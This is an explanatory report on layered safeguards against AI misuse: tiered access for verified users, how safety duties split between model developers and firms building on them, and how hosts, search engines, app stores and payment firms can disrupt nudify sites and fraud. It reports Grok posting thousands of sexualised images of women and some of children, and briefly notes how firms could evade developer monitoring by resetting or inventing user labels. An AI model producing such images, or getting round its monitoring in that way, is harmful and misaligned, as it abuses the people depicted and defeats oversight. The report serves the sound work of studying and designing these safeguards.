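Some legitimate work requires help that a deployer blocks for most users. Tiered access gives verified users fewer restrictions and lets the deployer be stricter with everyone else. It also eases the base-rate problem, because it moves the scientists and security specialists who cause many of the false alarms into a group with its own rules.

OpenAI runs a biology programme for organisations. It verifies each institution, reviews its intended use and holds it accountable for the result. In the programme's earlier version, OpenAI also considered the applicant's biosafety and security. An approved laboratory can get detailed dual-use answers, but OpenAI continues to monitor it and still blocks help with weapons.

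The cybersecurity programme accepts individuals who prove their identity, as well as companies applying for their teams. Individuals must switch on extra account security, since anyone who stole an approved account would get its privileges too. OpenAI has published figures for how much difference the fuller level of access, called Daybreak Blue, makes to Astra:

| Task | Completed with standard safeguards | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
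|---|---|---|
| Building a working demonstration that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
| Mock attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders build such demonstrations to decide which flaws to repair first. Approval doesn't remove every restriction. In a separate test, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, even with Daybreak Blue.

The size of the gap in the table shows how much depends on who qualifies. A biologist without an institution can't use a programme for organisations. A volunteer who maintains free software may be unwilling to hand over an identity document, and a small hospital may have nobody with the time to apply. OpenAI also restricts access from countries and organisations it considers high-risk, which excludes honest defenders there regardless of their record. Such programmes favour large, established institutions, although small ones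 are often the least able to defend themselves.

Verification can also fail after a user is approved. The approved person may turn to misuse, or an outsider may take over the account, and either would then face fewer filters than an unverified user. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its planning for this reason. The obvious remedy is to keep monitoring approved accounts, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that this may be inappropriate for users who handle classified or sensitive information. In those cases the deployer must rely much more on the initial check and the customer's own security.

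### When one firm builds on another's model

So far the deployer has mostly been the company that trained the model. Many deployers instead pay for access to another company's model, or download an open-weight one, and build their own product on it. Safeguards are then divided between the two firms roughly as follows.

| Safeguard | The firm uses the developer's API | The firm runs an open-weight model |
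|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer maintains it | It comes with the model, but alterations may weaken it |
| Screening for the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons | The developer can screen all traffic | The firm must add it |
| Screening for harms particular to the product | The firm must add it | The firm must add it |
| Checks on the firm | The developer | Usually nobody |
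| Checks on the firm's users | The firm | The firm |
| Linking one user's requests over time | The firm; the developer only if the firm identifies its users | The firm |
| Suspending one user | The firm; the developer only if the firm identifies its users | The firm |

A tutoring company with 50,000 pupils might send all their questions to a developer through one account. If one pupil asks a series of alarming chemistry questions, the developer may flag each of them without knowing that they came from the same person. The tutoring company knows who asked, but may never learn about the flags. The two firms can then easily fall into the shirking described earlier, where each assumes that the other is watching and nobody investigates the user.

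The developer's only reliable sanction in this situation is to cut off the whole company, which it will hesitate to do because that would punish 50,000 pupils for one person's behaviour. With GPT-5, OpenAI therefore introduced a "safety identifier", a label that a firm can attach to each request to show which user sent it. OpenAI can then hold back answers to a suspicious user until its monitor has checked them, or reject that user's future requests, without affecting anyone else. If OpenAI sees repeated harmful requests from a firm that doesn't use the label, it recommends that the firm start using it, and may withdraw access if the firm refuses.

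The label works only if the firm applies it properly. A careless firm might give each user a new label at every visit, so no pattern builds up. A dishonest firm could spread its own requests across invented users. OpenAI says it looks for signs of firms trying to get round its safeguards, but it can't tell whether two labels belong to the same person without relying on the firm.

The developer is poorly placed to recognise misuse that depends on the product. A request for a warm, persuasive message to a lonely widower is normal in a writing assistant, but alarming in a dating app when the same user has sent the message to thirty people. Only the app's operator can see those recipients. A firm that adds no monitoring because the model already refuses dangerous chemistry questions will miss the misuse it is most likely to face.

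A firm that runs an open-weight model can't count on the developer to notice when the firm's safeguards stop working. Staffing is a bigger obstacle than software. Classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are free, but a small firm may not have the staff to set the thresholds, review the flags and answer appeals.

A firm that uses an API can close much of the gap through its contract with the developer. The contract should state which harms each side screens for, how the firm identifies its users, who reviews flags, and how quickly each side must tell the other about a suspected misuser. It should also require the developer to give notice before it weakens or removes a safeguard that the firm relies on. A two-person start-up can't review much, whatever it signs, so a developer that sells to such firms should leave its own screening on by default and plan as if the firms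 had none.

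## What hosting sites, app stores and social platforms can do

Nudify sites turn ordinary photographs into nude images. Their operators profit from this misuse, so it is up to the companies whose services they rely on to stop them. Researchers have measured this trade unusually closely, so there is some evidence of what happens when one of those companies refuses to do business with them.

The largest count of "nudify" websites comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), which found 181 through ordinary search engines in March 2026. Together the sites had averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month since December, although someone who used two sites may have been counted twice.

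Many victims of sexual deepfakes are private people. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask each other for sexual images. They identified 24,105 fake images and videos and classed 55.8% as showing people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of the difference arises because earlier research covered sites such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities. The software that classified the victims was also right for only 88% of test images. But even if the share is only roughly half, it matters when choosing safeguards, because a private person may never learn that an image exists and so can't report it.

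### Sites that host models

A model host can reject a model made for this purpose at upload or delete it later. Many of these models are small add-on files that teach a general image model to reproduce one person's face and body from as few as 20 photographs. Researchers have counted nearly 35,000 of them available to the public since late 2022.

After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, those models moved to Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, but *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on people reporting models and on moderation at a very large scale.

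The ban did cause some inconvenience. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. One user complained that people now had to make their own celebrity models and that he couldn't find the two he wanted. Mentions of models and related tools rose briefly in July and August, which Medeiros and colleagues regard as possible displacement from Civitai. But their data starts after the ban, so it doesn't show what level of mentions was normal before it.

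Deleting a model after publication often doesn't stop people from downloading it. Cui and colleagues found links to 1,451 sexual models on the board they studied, and nearly all of the links led to a single archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend that hosts focus on stopping harmful models before publication. The trade's reliance on one archive is also a weakness, because the archive itself needs a web host.

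Even a perfect ban on these add-on files would mostly protect famous women. Almost all the sexual models of specific people that Cui and colleagues found depicted female celebrities. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one photograph of her and a general tool, which may be a website that requires no technical skill.

### Cloud, delivery and sign-in companies

Nudify sites use ordinary internet services from well-known companies. In 2025 the researcher Santiago Lakatos and the investigative publication Indicator reviewed 85 of the sites by hand. The source code suggested that 62 of them used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Content delivery services keep copies of a site on computers around the world so that it loads quickly, and they usually protect it against attempts to overload it.

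The Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran an automated survey of the 181 sites in its sample and found a similar concentration. Cloudflare served 104 of them and Vercel, a smaller company, served 28, so two firms could disrupt nearly three quarters of the sites. The institute says nothing suggests that these providers know what their customers do. It also warns that operators can rebuild quickly elsewhere, and that one-off removals will achieve little unless providers coordinate.

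A provider that closes one site should also look for others under the same control. The institute closely examined 28 busy sites and found among them at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator. Withdrawing Google sign-in is a milder step because the site would stay open, but customers would have to create a separate account and might trust the site less without Google's name on it.

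A single provider can help bring down a large site by refusing to serve it. MrDeepFakes, a deepfake site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after losing an unnamed provider, and its operators said they could not continue because they had lost data. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined 4chan and two unnamed forums to find out whether the abuse declined or moved. The closure came a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a law against sharing intimate images without consent, so the study had to treat the two as one event.

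They compared each forum's section for fake images with a synthetic control, a weighted average of the forum's sections for other pornography that had closely followed the fake-image section before the event. The control estimates what would have happened without the event. Over the next 23 weeks, the fake-image section of the first forum received on average 737 more posts a week than its control. The AI section of the second received 103 more, and 4chan's request board 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images of real people.

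These figures are good evidence that activity on the three forums did not fall, but much weaker evidence that MrDeepFakes' users moved there. Posting on the first forum started to pull ahead in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for much of the second half of April. Better AI tools would also have increased posting in the fake-image sections but not in the others, and with this method that difference could look like an effect of the closure. MrDeepFakes had recorded about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if its recent rate was several times higher, its users can hardly account for most of the increase.

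MrDeepFakes itself is a clearer case of displacement, since it opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018. One provider's refusal can destroy a site and its archive, but demand for the images will support another site unless the next provider refuses too.

### Search engines, advertisers and social platforms

New customers have to find a nudify site before they can use it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced 161 million visits to the ten most popular nudify sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

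| Where the visit came from | Visits | Share | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example from a typed address | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Hosting and delivery companies |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | Those websites and their hosts |
| Social platforms | 5.8 million | 3.6% | The platforms |
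| Display advertisements | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Advertising companies |

The small figures for advertisements and social platforms record only how people arrived on each visit. Someone who finds a site through an advertisement, then returns ten times by typing its address, adds one visit to the bottom row and ten to the top row. Closing the routes through which people find the sites could therefore reduce direct visits later, although it would do little about existing customers.

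Search engines have the most obvious opportunity, since they can move nudify sites down the results, remove them, or show a warning. Ding and colleagues cite a test on Google in which searches for a public figure's name plus "deepfake" produced a deepfake site on the first page more than 99% of the time. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer users away from such results. Articles that rank the "best" tools also appear high in the results, so if a search engine hides only the tools' own sites, people can still reach the tools in two clicks.

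Advertising companies can reject an advertisement or close the advertiser's account. Meta had promised to act against advertisements for nudify apps, and in June 2025 it sued a company behind a network of such apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical advertisements for these tools aimed at UK users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. The count includes weeks before the lawsuit, so it does not show how much Meta improved afterwards. But identical advertisements should be the easiest to stop, because software can reject copies once a reviewer has rejected one.

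The provider that stopped serving MrDeepFakes made one decision about one customer, whereas Meta has to judge every advertisement. Its advertisers can return under new names, and it earns money from each prohibited advertisement it misses. Meta could reduce these repeat decisions by verifying advertisers' identities and blocking the websites that the advertisements link to.

Blocking destinations would also work on social platforms. The institute found 5,745 direct links to nudify sites in posts on X, and two sites accounted for 82% of them. If X had blocked those two addresses, it would have broken most of the links without judging individual posts. The operators could register new addresses, but they would lose the links already in circulation. YouTube sent the top ten sites 1.8 million visitors in three months, more than X did, partly through videos that offered discount codes.

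Closing individual accounts is less promising. Medeiros and colleagues also examined 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to AI-generated sexual content. They found 3,683 that mentioned a commercial nudify app, and two thirds of these included a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits if someone used it. The average promoter posted such links only 2.4 times, so he would probably have finished before a moderator banned him. Reddit's moderators had not banned any of the ten most active promoters from the communities where they posted.

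Taking away the reward seems to have more effect. In October 2025 the most widely promoted app changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and remove users' credits. Mentions of the app fell sharply, and most later ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other apps, so a platform would do better to block referral links for all such apps at once.

### App stores and messaging services

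An app store can reject an app before anyone downloads it, or later remove it from search results and sale. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though that figure includes people who wanted them for other purposes. Both companies removed dozens of apps after press coverage.

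The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both stores again in March and still found nudify apps easily with common search terms. By June the same searches no longer produced them. This is some of the better evidence that a gatekeeper can clean up its own service, but it took repeated outside investigations, and the searches might have missed apps advertised under harmless descriptions. The stores also cannot control websites opened in a phone's browser.

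Messaging services are harder to assess because much of their activity is private. The institute found at least 36 bots (automated accounts) on Telegram that make fake nude images, and public channels with as many as 74,000 members. Telegram can close bots and public channels without reading private messages, but users can move to alternatives immediately. When one bot stopped working, a Reddit user asked whether there was a backup, another complained about losing credits, and a third replied with a referral link to an alternative.

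### Removing, matching and labelling images

Once someone has shared an image, the platform can still limit how far it spreads. The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a report. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement, and Medeiros and colleagues mention a concern that it may enforce it selectively.

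The forum studies can't yet be used to judge the deadline because all their data date from before it applied. The Act gives victims something definite to demand, but they must first know that the image exists. Cui and colleagues found that images of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so these victims may not learn of an image until somebody sends it to their school or employer.

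Image matching can save a victim from reporting every copy. Software turns a picture into a short code, called a hash, and platforms compare the codes of new uploads with those on a list. With StopNCII.org, a free service for adults, the victim creates the code on her own device without sending the picture to anyone. Codes designed for this purpose still match after small changes such as resizing. They don't match a newly generated image of the same person, which a misuser can produce in minutes. Matching is therefore most useful against the repeated sharing of one picture, and it works only on platforms that use the list.

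Labelling a picture as AI-generated may help a victim convince an employer that it is false, but the picture can humiliate the victim even when viewers know it is fake. Ding and colleagues note that even the unconvincing fakes of the 2010s did serious harm. One of the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied already has a tag for AI-generated pictures, which users can use to find them, and posts under that tag were the ones that increased.

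Automatic labelling also misses some fake images. Cui and colleagues eventually identified 15,902 of them, but a leading commercial detector had classed 2,363 of these as real photographs. In those pictures, AI had replaced only the clothing. A second detector caught them, but it had been trained on only 206 images, so the true number of misses is uncertain.

### Grok and the loss of independent layers

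The model, the service and the platform usually belong to different companies, but with Grok they belonged to one group. xAI developed and ran the chatbot, and the group's social platform, X, displayed its pictures. Users replied to women's photographs on X and asked Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly in the same conversation.

In early January 2026 Grok was producing more than 6,700 such images an hour, according to a Bloomberg report that Ding and colleagues cite. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them from the two weeks around New Year.

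Three safeguards could have prevented Grok from posting thousands of images of digitally undressed women on X: the model's refusals, filters on its requests and answers, and moderation of posts on X. The same owners controlled all three, so a single cause could make them all fail. If another company's chatbot had posted the images, X could have disconnected it the same day and blamed that company, but disconnecting Grok meant withdrawing the group's own product.

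The group also had warning. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in public replies. In the 4chan comments that Medeiros and colleagues collected later that year, about one in eight mentions of an image model referred to Grok.

Because the same group owns X and Grok, the problem should at least have been easier to fix. Limiting Grok on X to paying subscribers had left other ways to use the model, but the group added further safeguards on 14 January. Grok then appears to have stopped fulfilling the requests, although users still made more than 15,000 in March. In late March, however, the institute could still see sexualised images that Grok had posted in December. Since the group's own chatbot had posted these images, X did not need victims' reports or image matching to find them.

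That left gatekeepers outside the group. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much the threat contributed to the changes. The threat was credible because Apple had no stake in Grok's success and controlled access to the App Store, which the group needed. When one company is responsible for several safeguards in a plan, an assessor should treat them as not fully independent and check which outsider could still refuse to cooperate.

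### Laws against the tools, and the cost of removing too much

Removing images leaves the tools that made them available, so some governments now target the tools. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), changes to the EU's AI Act ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Medeiros and colleagues describe the measure as a ban on nudify tools but date it to December 2027 at the earliest, when some of the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law that forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting people use it to nudify images.

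Many operators will probably ignore such laws. Since July 2025 the UK has required sites with pornographic content to check visitors' ages. Of the 163 nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from the UK, only two checked ages. The institute identified 14 companies behind the sites, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. A ban may therefore have most effect on the hosts, app stores and advertising companies that serve the operators, because it removes any doubt about whether the operators' business is legitimate.

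Definitions are difficult because shops use clothes-changing software to sell fashion and many people edit photographs for fun. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to create these images, which excludes general editing software but may also exclude a company that ignores obvious misuse of its software. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a company that lacked reasonable safeguards if someone used its image generator to make such images. This covers careless companies, but cautious ones may respond by blocking lawful nudity and pictures of public figures altogether.

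Private rules can be broader still. Civitai bans models of any real person's likeness, living or dead, in any context. The ban covers abusive models, but also a cartoonist's model for mocking a president and a performer's model of her own face. A general ban is much easier to enforce than a rule about consent, because a moderator cannot tell from a picture whether the person agreed. It is a reasonable choice for one site among many, but would be a serious restriction if every host adopted it.

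Deadlines create a similar pressure to remove too much. A platform that leaves up an abusive image for three days may face FTC action, while wrongly removing a lawful picture usually only annoys a user. Under time pressure, platforms will tend to remove whatever someone reports, including an adult performer's own work or a news photograph that its subject dislikes. Matching can spread such a mistake, because one wrong entry on a shared list could block a lawful picture on every platform that uses the list.

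Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recall that Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking in 2018 and that two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks. Later research found no apparent effect on violence against women. Within months, advertising had grown on foreign sites outside the reach of US law.

A rule that protects only the people who post these images does not protect free expression very well, because leaving the images up suppresses the expression of the people who appear in them, mostly women and girls. Ding and colleagues describe victims who withdraw from online life, and schools in Australia and South Korea that let pupils remove their photographs from the yearbook. In a Save the Children survey of young people in Spain, which Lakatos and Indicator cite, one in five said that someone had made a fake nude of them before they turned 18.

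Lawful users lose almost nothing when gatekeepers drop a service sold openly for undressing strangers in photos. Blocking an entire general photo editor or social platform would hurt far more people than it protected, so it is better to block particular requests, links and pictures, hide a reported image at once, and give whoever posted it a quick appeal to a person who can restore it.

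## What payment firms and banks can do

Most nudify sites exist to make money, so their operators depend on payment firms to collect it. A payment firm can refuse to serve such a site with a single decision. Banks can also interrupt fraud by stopping a victim's transfer, but this is harder because the victim wants to pay and the transfer looks like thousands of legitimate ones.

### How a card payment works

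*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes five parties to a card payment: the customer, the issuing bank that gave the customer the card, a card network such as Visa, the merchant, and the merchant's bank, known as the acquiring bank. When someone buys credits on a website, the merchant sends the card number and the price to the acquiring bank, which asks the issuing bank for approval through the network, often in real time. If the issuing bank agrees, it sets the money aside and transfers it, typically within about a day.

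Banks often pay a processor to handle the technical work. Some processors also recruit merchants and pass the merchants' payments to an acquiring bank. Several firms can therefore refuse a merchant, but each sees different parts of the merchant's business.

| Firm | What it can refuse | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bank | A payment, or all payments of a certain kind | It sees the merchant's category, country and bank, but no list of what the customer bought |
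| Card network | A bank's or processor's right to serve merchants | It usually reaches the merchant only through those firms |
| Acquiring bank | The merchant | The merchant may disguise its business, and the bank earns fees from it |
| Processor | The merchant | As for the acquiring bank, whose rules it must also follow |

The acquiring bank has the strongest financial reason to be careful, because it has to cover the refunds if customers dispute their payments and the merchant has disappeared. Many banks therefore refuse whole categories of business they consider high-risk, including pornography and online pharmacies. Firms that accept such merchants may charge 10% of sales or more, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2%. They also commonly hold back a tenth of the merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days as security, and a merchant accused of a crime can lose all of it.

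Some merchants avoid these checks by passing their sales through an account that a bank approved for another business, so the issuing bank sees a payment to a harmless-looking shop. Card networks fine acquiring banks for this, which gives those banks a reason to check what their merchants actually sell.

### What happened to spammers and attack sellers

The best evidence on cutting off payments predates today's AI tools. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied spam that advertised medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010 and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the money. Just three banks served the sellers behind over 95% of this spam.

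The spammers depended heavily on some other suppliers too. One company had registered almost 40% of the web domains in the spam, but a spammer could buy a new domain for a dollar or less. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks wanted such customers. When Levchenko and colleagues continued buying for another four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. A supplier's refusal therefore hurts a seller most when few other suppliers will replace it, even if that supplier has a small share of the market.

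Levchenko and colleagues suggested that US issuing banks could refuse certain online payments to the banks that served spammers. A few test purchases would keep the list of banks up to date, probably faster than the sellers could open new accounts. Nobody would need to persuade banks in countries where the sales might be legal, but the refusals would also block any honest merchants in the same category who used the listed banks.

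The card networks instead made it easier for brand owners to complain. An owner would make a test purchase from a site selling counterfeits and send the evidence to the network, which identified the acquiring bank and told it to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 groups of sellers over two years and recorded what happened after each merchant account stopped working.

| Next result for the seller | Accounts without a complaint | Accounts with a complaint |
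|---|---|---|
| Took payment through another account at the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Took payment through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further successful purchase | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints were clearly associated with sellers having to change banks. But overall, sellers who had faced a complaint were hardly more likely to stop taking payments than those who had lost an account for another reason. Changing banks was still expensive, because sellers lost income while they looked for a new bank and could forfeit the money their old bank was holding, which in many cases was more than $1 million.

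The results for pirated software were much better. Sellers took no further payments after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. The numbers are small, but sellers' messages support them, and one forum member wrote that every such sales programme had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because it targeted all the software sellers and pursued each new account. A bank had little reason to accept a customer who would bring it a complaint within weeks. Online pharmacies were richer and more numerous, and the complaints against them were less thorough.

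Some surviving pharmacies began phoning customers or demanding identity documents to keep out test buyers, which also drove away real customers. One promoter said customers were completing only about 10% of their orders.

PayPal took part in a similar experiment against services that let customers pay to knock someone else's website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) monitored 23 of these services and reported their accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them. The average account lasted about eight days before the reports began and about three days afterwards. Customers could not pay by PayPal 63% of the time, up from 20%. Seven services closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

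The share of services able to take PayPal payments fell from over 70% to about 50% within a day or two of the first reports. There was no comparison group, but something else is unlikely to have caused such a sudden drop. Continuing to disrupt the services' payments took constant work, because they opened new accounts and hid their web addresses from PayPal.

Many customers did not follow the sellers to Bitcoin. In *Undermining Cybercrime* (2017), Pandey, Brunt and McCoy analysed the leaked records of one large attack service from July 2014 to July 2016 and found that people who had paid through regulated firms were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Karami and colleagues had also found that fewer than 2% of the people who registered with a Bitcoin-only service bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two services that accepted PayPal. But the Bitcoin-only service was in the news,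 which may have attracted people who registered out of curiosity.

A payment firm can therefore reduce misuse even when the seller stays in business. But the four studies share an author, Damon McCoy, and all date from a time when many casual customers lacked the knowledge or patience to pay in Bitcoin.

### Cutting off image-abuse services

The 47 US state attorneys general who wrote to search companies about sexual deepfakes in August 2025 sent a similar letter to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay. They asked each firm to explain how it removed sellers of deepfake tools and images, and to promise to do more. They wanted the firms to look for such sellers themselves instead of waiting for reports. The letter appealed to the firms' own terms of service, which typically already forbid harmful uses, but imposed no legal duty.

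The attorneys general praised some firms for already acting, and cited a report that a card processor had cut off Civitai. Pressure from payment firms may have contributed to Civitai's ban on models of real people that year, although users then moved many of the models elsewhere. Payment firms can influence a site that also has a lawful business to protect, but they can't stop people from sharing model files for free.

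Dedicated nudify sites have less to lose and can take payment in more ways. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found references to Square on 39 of the 181 sites it surveyed, to Stripe on 25 and to PayPal on 20. It did not check whether these firms served the sites, and an operator can display a trusted logo without having an account. A payment firm could check by trying to buy credits, which would not require uploading a photograph.

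The institute traced payments on 28 of the sites and found that card payment options led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer fills in a familiar card form, and the intermediary pays the site in cryptocurrency. This removes much of the inconvenience that deterred the attack services' customers a decade ago, so cutting off a nudify site's own merchant account would probably achieve less today than the PayPal experiment suggests.

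An intermediary that accepts cards still needs an acquiring bank, which gives the card networks some influence over it. If the networks refused to serve it, they would also affect customers who buy cryptocurrency for ordinary reasons. They could instead require it to drop nudify sites as customers, and threaten to cut off its card access only if it kept serving them.

One site with more than a million estimated visits a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies and recruits "dealers", who collect customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo, Cash App and Revolut. It advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for dealers. Their accounts probably receive many payments from strangers and quickly pass the money on. Banks already look for this pattern in accounts that handle money from fraud, so better detection could help against both kinds of misuse.

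Customers can buy Stars, Telegram's internal currency, through Apple's or Google's app store and spend them on bots that make nude images. The app store processes an ordinary purchase of Stars and cannot directly see what the customer later buys with them. Telegram runs both the currency and the bots, so it is best placed to refuse these payments. At least four of the 28 sites the institute examined accepted Stars, and many Telegram bots accept only Stars or other in-app payments. Apple and Google forbid apps that make such images, but their payment systems indirectly help to fund such services.

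Closing one bot at a time achieves little. Tom Jarvis, in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* (2026), an investigation for the Centre for Information Resilience, found bots with consecutive numbers in their names, which suggests that operators replace those that Telegram removes. But a new bot may use the same credit bundles, invoice wording, refund terms or support account as the old one. A payment firm that records these details can recognise an operator who returns under another name. Cryptocurrency wallet addresses can also connect services, although some processors create a new address for every payment.

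Jarvis points out that investigators can document most of this without paying the operator, by saving menus, prices and invoice previews. But they may have to attempt a card purchase to find out which bank serves the site. Makers of medicines and software paid for such purchases because counterfeits cost them sales. The women whose photographs people upload to nudify sites have no comparable industry to fund test purchases. Unless the card networks or a public body pays for regular ones, payment firms are likely to hear mainly about the sites that journalists happen to investigate.

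### Stopping a fraud victim's transfer

In an impersonation fraud, the victim instructs the bank to send money to an account the fraudster controls. AI can help the fraudster write a script or imitate a relative's voice, but the bank sees only the payment and the two accounts. It therefore has to look for signs of fraud that don't depend on how the fraudster persuaded the victim.

The sending bank knows the victim's habits and may notice an unusually large payment to a new recipient. The receiving bank can see whether the account is new, collects money from many strangers, or is emptied as soon as each payment arrives. Neither bank has all of this information. The fraudster may also be on the phone, coaching the victim through the sending bank's warnings.

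A payee check compares the name the victim enters with the name on the receiving account. It can expose a fraudster who claims to be a builder or a tax office but uses somebody else's account. It helps much less if the fraudster has opened an account in a convincing business name or has prepared the victim for a mismatch, for example by saying that the company uses its accountant's account.

Many frauds depend on urgency, which a bank can counter by delaying the payment. If a caller who sounds like a woman's daughter says she needs bail money within the hour, a delay of a few hours may give the mother time to reach her real daughter. The bank can also use the time to call the customer and ask open questions about the payment. A delay is less effective against a long deception, because someone who has trusted a fake investment adviser for six months will probably still trust him the next day.

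Delays also affect honest customers, who may be completing a house purchase or paying a hospital. A bank can limit the harm by delaying only payments that look unusual in several ways and by letting customers arrange large payments in advance. As with AI companies' filters, the share of the bank's warnings that are correct matters more to honest customers than the share of frauds it catches.

Banks will invest more in these checks if they bear some of the losses. Since October 2024 the UK has required payment firms to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, with a limit of £85,000 when the rule began. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so a bank that gives a fraudster an account shares the cost even if it never dealt with the victim.

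Splitting the liability changes the banks' incentives. Suppose that one in 50 of the payments a bank considers suspicious is a fraud, with an average loss of £5,000. The expected loss per suspicious payment is £100, and the sending bank bears half, or £50. If a phone call would stop 60% of the frauds, each call saves the sending bank an average of £30, so it has a financial reason to make any call that costs less. If it had no liability, it would save nothing. If it bore the whole loss, each call would save it £60, but the receiving bank would have no direct financial reason to close the fraudster's account.

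Reimbursement also has drawbacks. Some customers may take less care if they expect to get their money back. The UK rule reduces this problem by making an exception for customers who were grossly negligent, but banks and victims may dispute whether the exception applies. Banks may also refuse accounts to people who look risky, such as recent immigrants with little financial history. Fraudsters can switch to payments the rule does not cover, such as transfers abroad or purchases of cryptocurrency.

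The share of victims who get their money back is a poor measure of whether a reimbursement rule prevents fraud, because it only shows who bore the loss. To judge prevention, an assessor would need the number of successful frauds and the total taken before reimbursement, including losses through routes the rule does not cover. A rise in reported cases would also be ambiguous, because victims have more reason to report a fraud when they can expect a refund.

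AI also threatens banks' own checks. A bank that opens accounts remotely may ask for a photograph of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face. Convincing fakes could help fraudsters open accounts to receive victims' money, and a cloned voice could get them into a victim's own account if the bank accepts voices as proof of identity. Banks need some checks that don't rely on how a person looks or sounds, such as confirmation from a device the customer already uses and close monitoring of new accounts' activity in their first weeks.

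### Who decides which lawful businesses get paid

Visa and Mastercard are so dominant in Western countries that a business they both reject can lose most of its customers. Critics say private companies should not have this much power over lawful trade, because nobody elected them and a rejected merchant may have no alternative.

Many banks have long refused to serve sex workers and adult performers because they consider the whole trade high-risk. In 2020 Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub because of unlawful videos on the site. Performers who sold lawful videos there lost Mastercard payments along with the people who had posted unlawful ones.

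Game developers had a similar experience in July 2025, after an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam removed some adult games, and Itch.io hid all of its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many that had nothing to do with the complaint. Mastercard denied requiring restrictions on any game, but Steam's owner, Valve, said processors had cited Mastercard's rules. With several firms involved, developers could not easily tell whose decision to challenge.

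The US government has taken up part of this objection. In March 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe about "debanking", the refusal of financial services. He warned Visa that it could violate the FTC Act, the main US consumer protection law, by refusing customers unfairly or against its own terms, or by helping other financial institutions to do so. His letter focused on political and religious views, but it also quoted an August 2025 executive order that condemned refusals based on "lawful business activities".

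Accounts differ on how specific the accusations were. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the letters cited publicly reported cases at PayPal and Stripe, while Banking Dive reports that the FTC cited no specific infractions by the companies. The letter to Visa gives no example of Visa itself refusing a customer.

The attorneys general want payment firms to find and remove more sellers of deepfake tools, while the FTC threatens action over unfair removals. Ferguson's letter also cites 11 past cases against payment companies and related firms for facilitating consumer fraud. A cautious firm might respond by removing only businesses that have already attracted bad publicity, which would leave most of the nudify trade untouched and still put controversial but lawful merchants at risk of removal.

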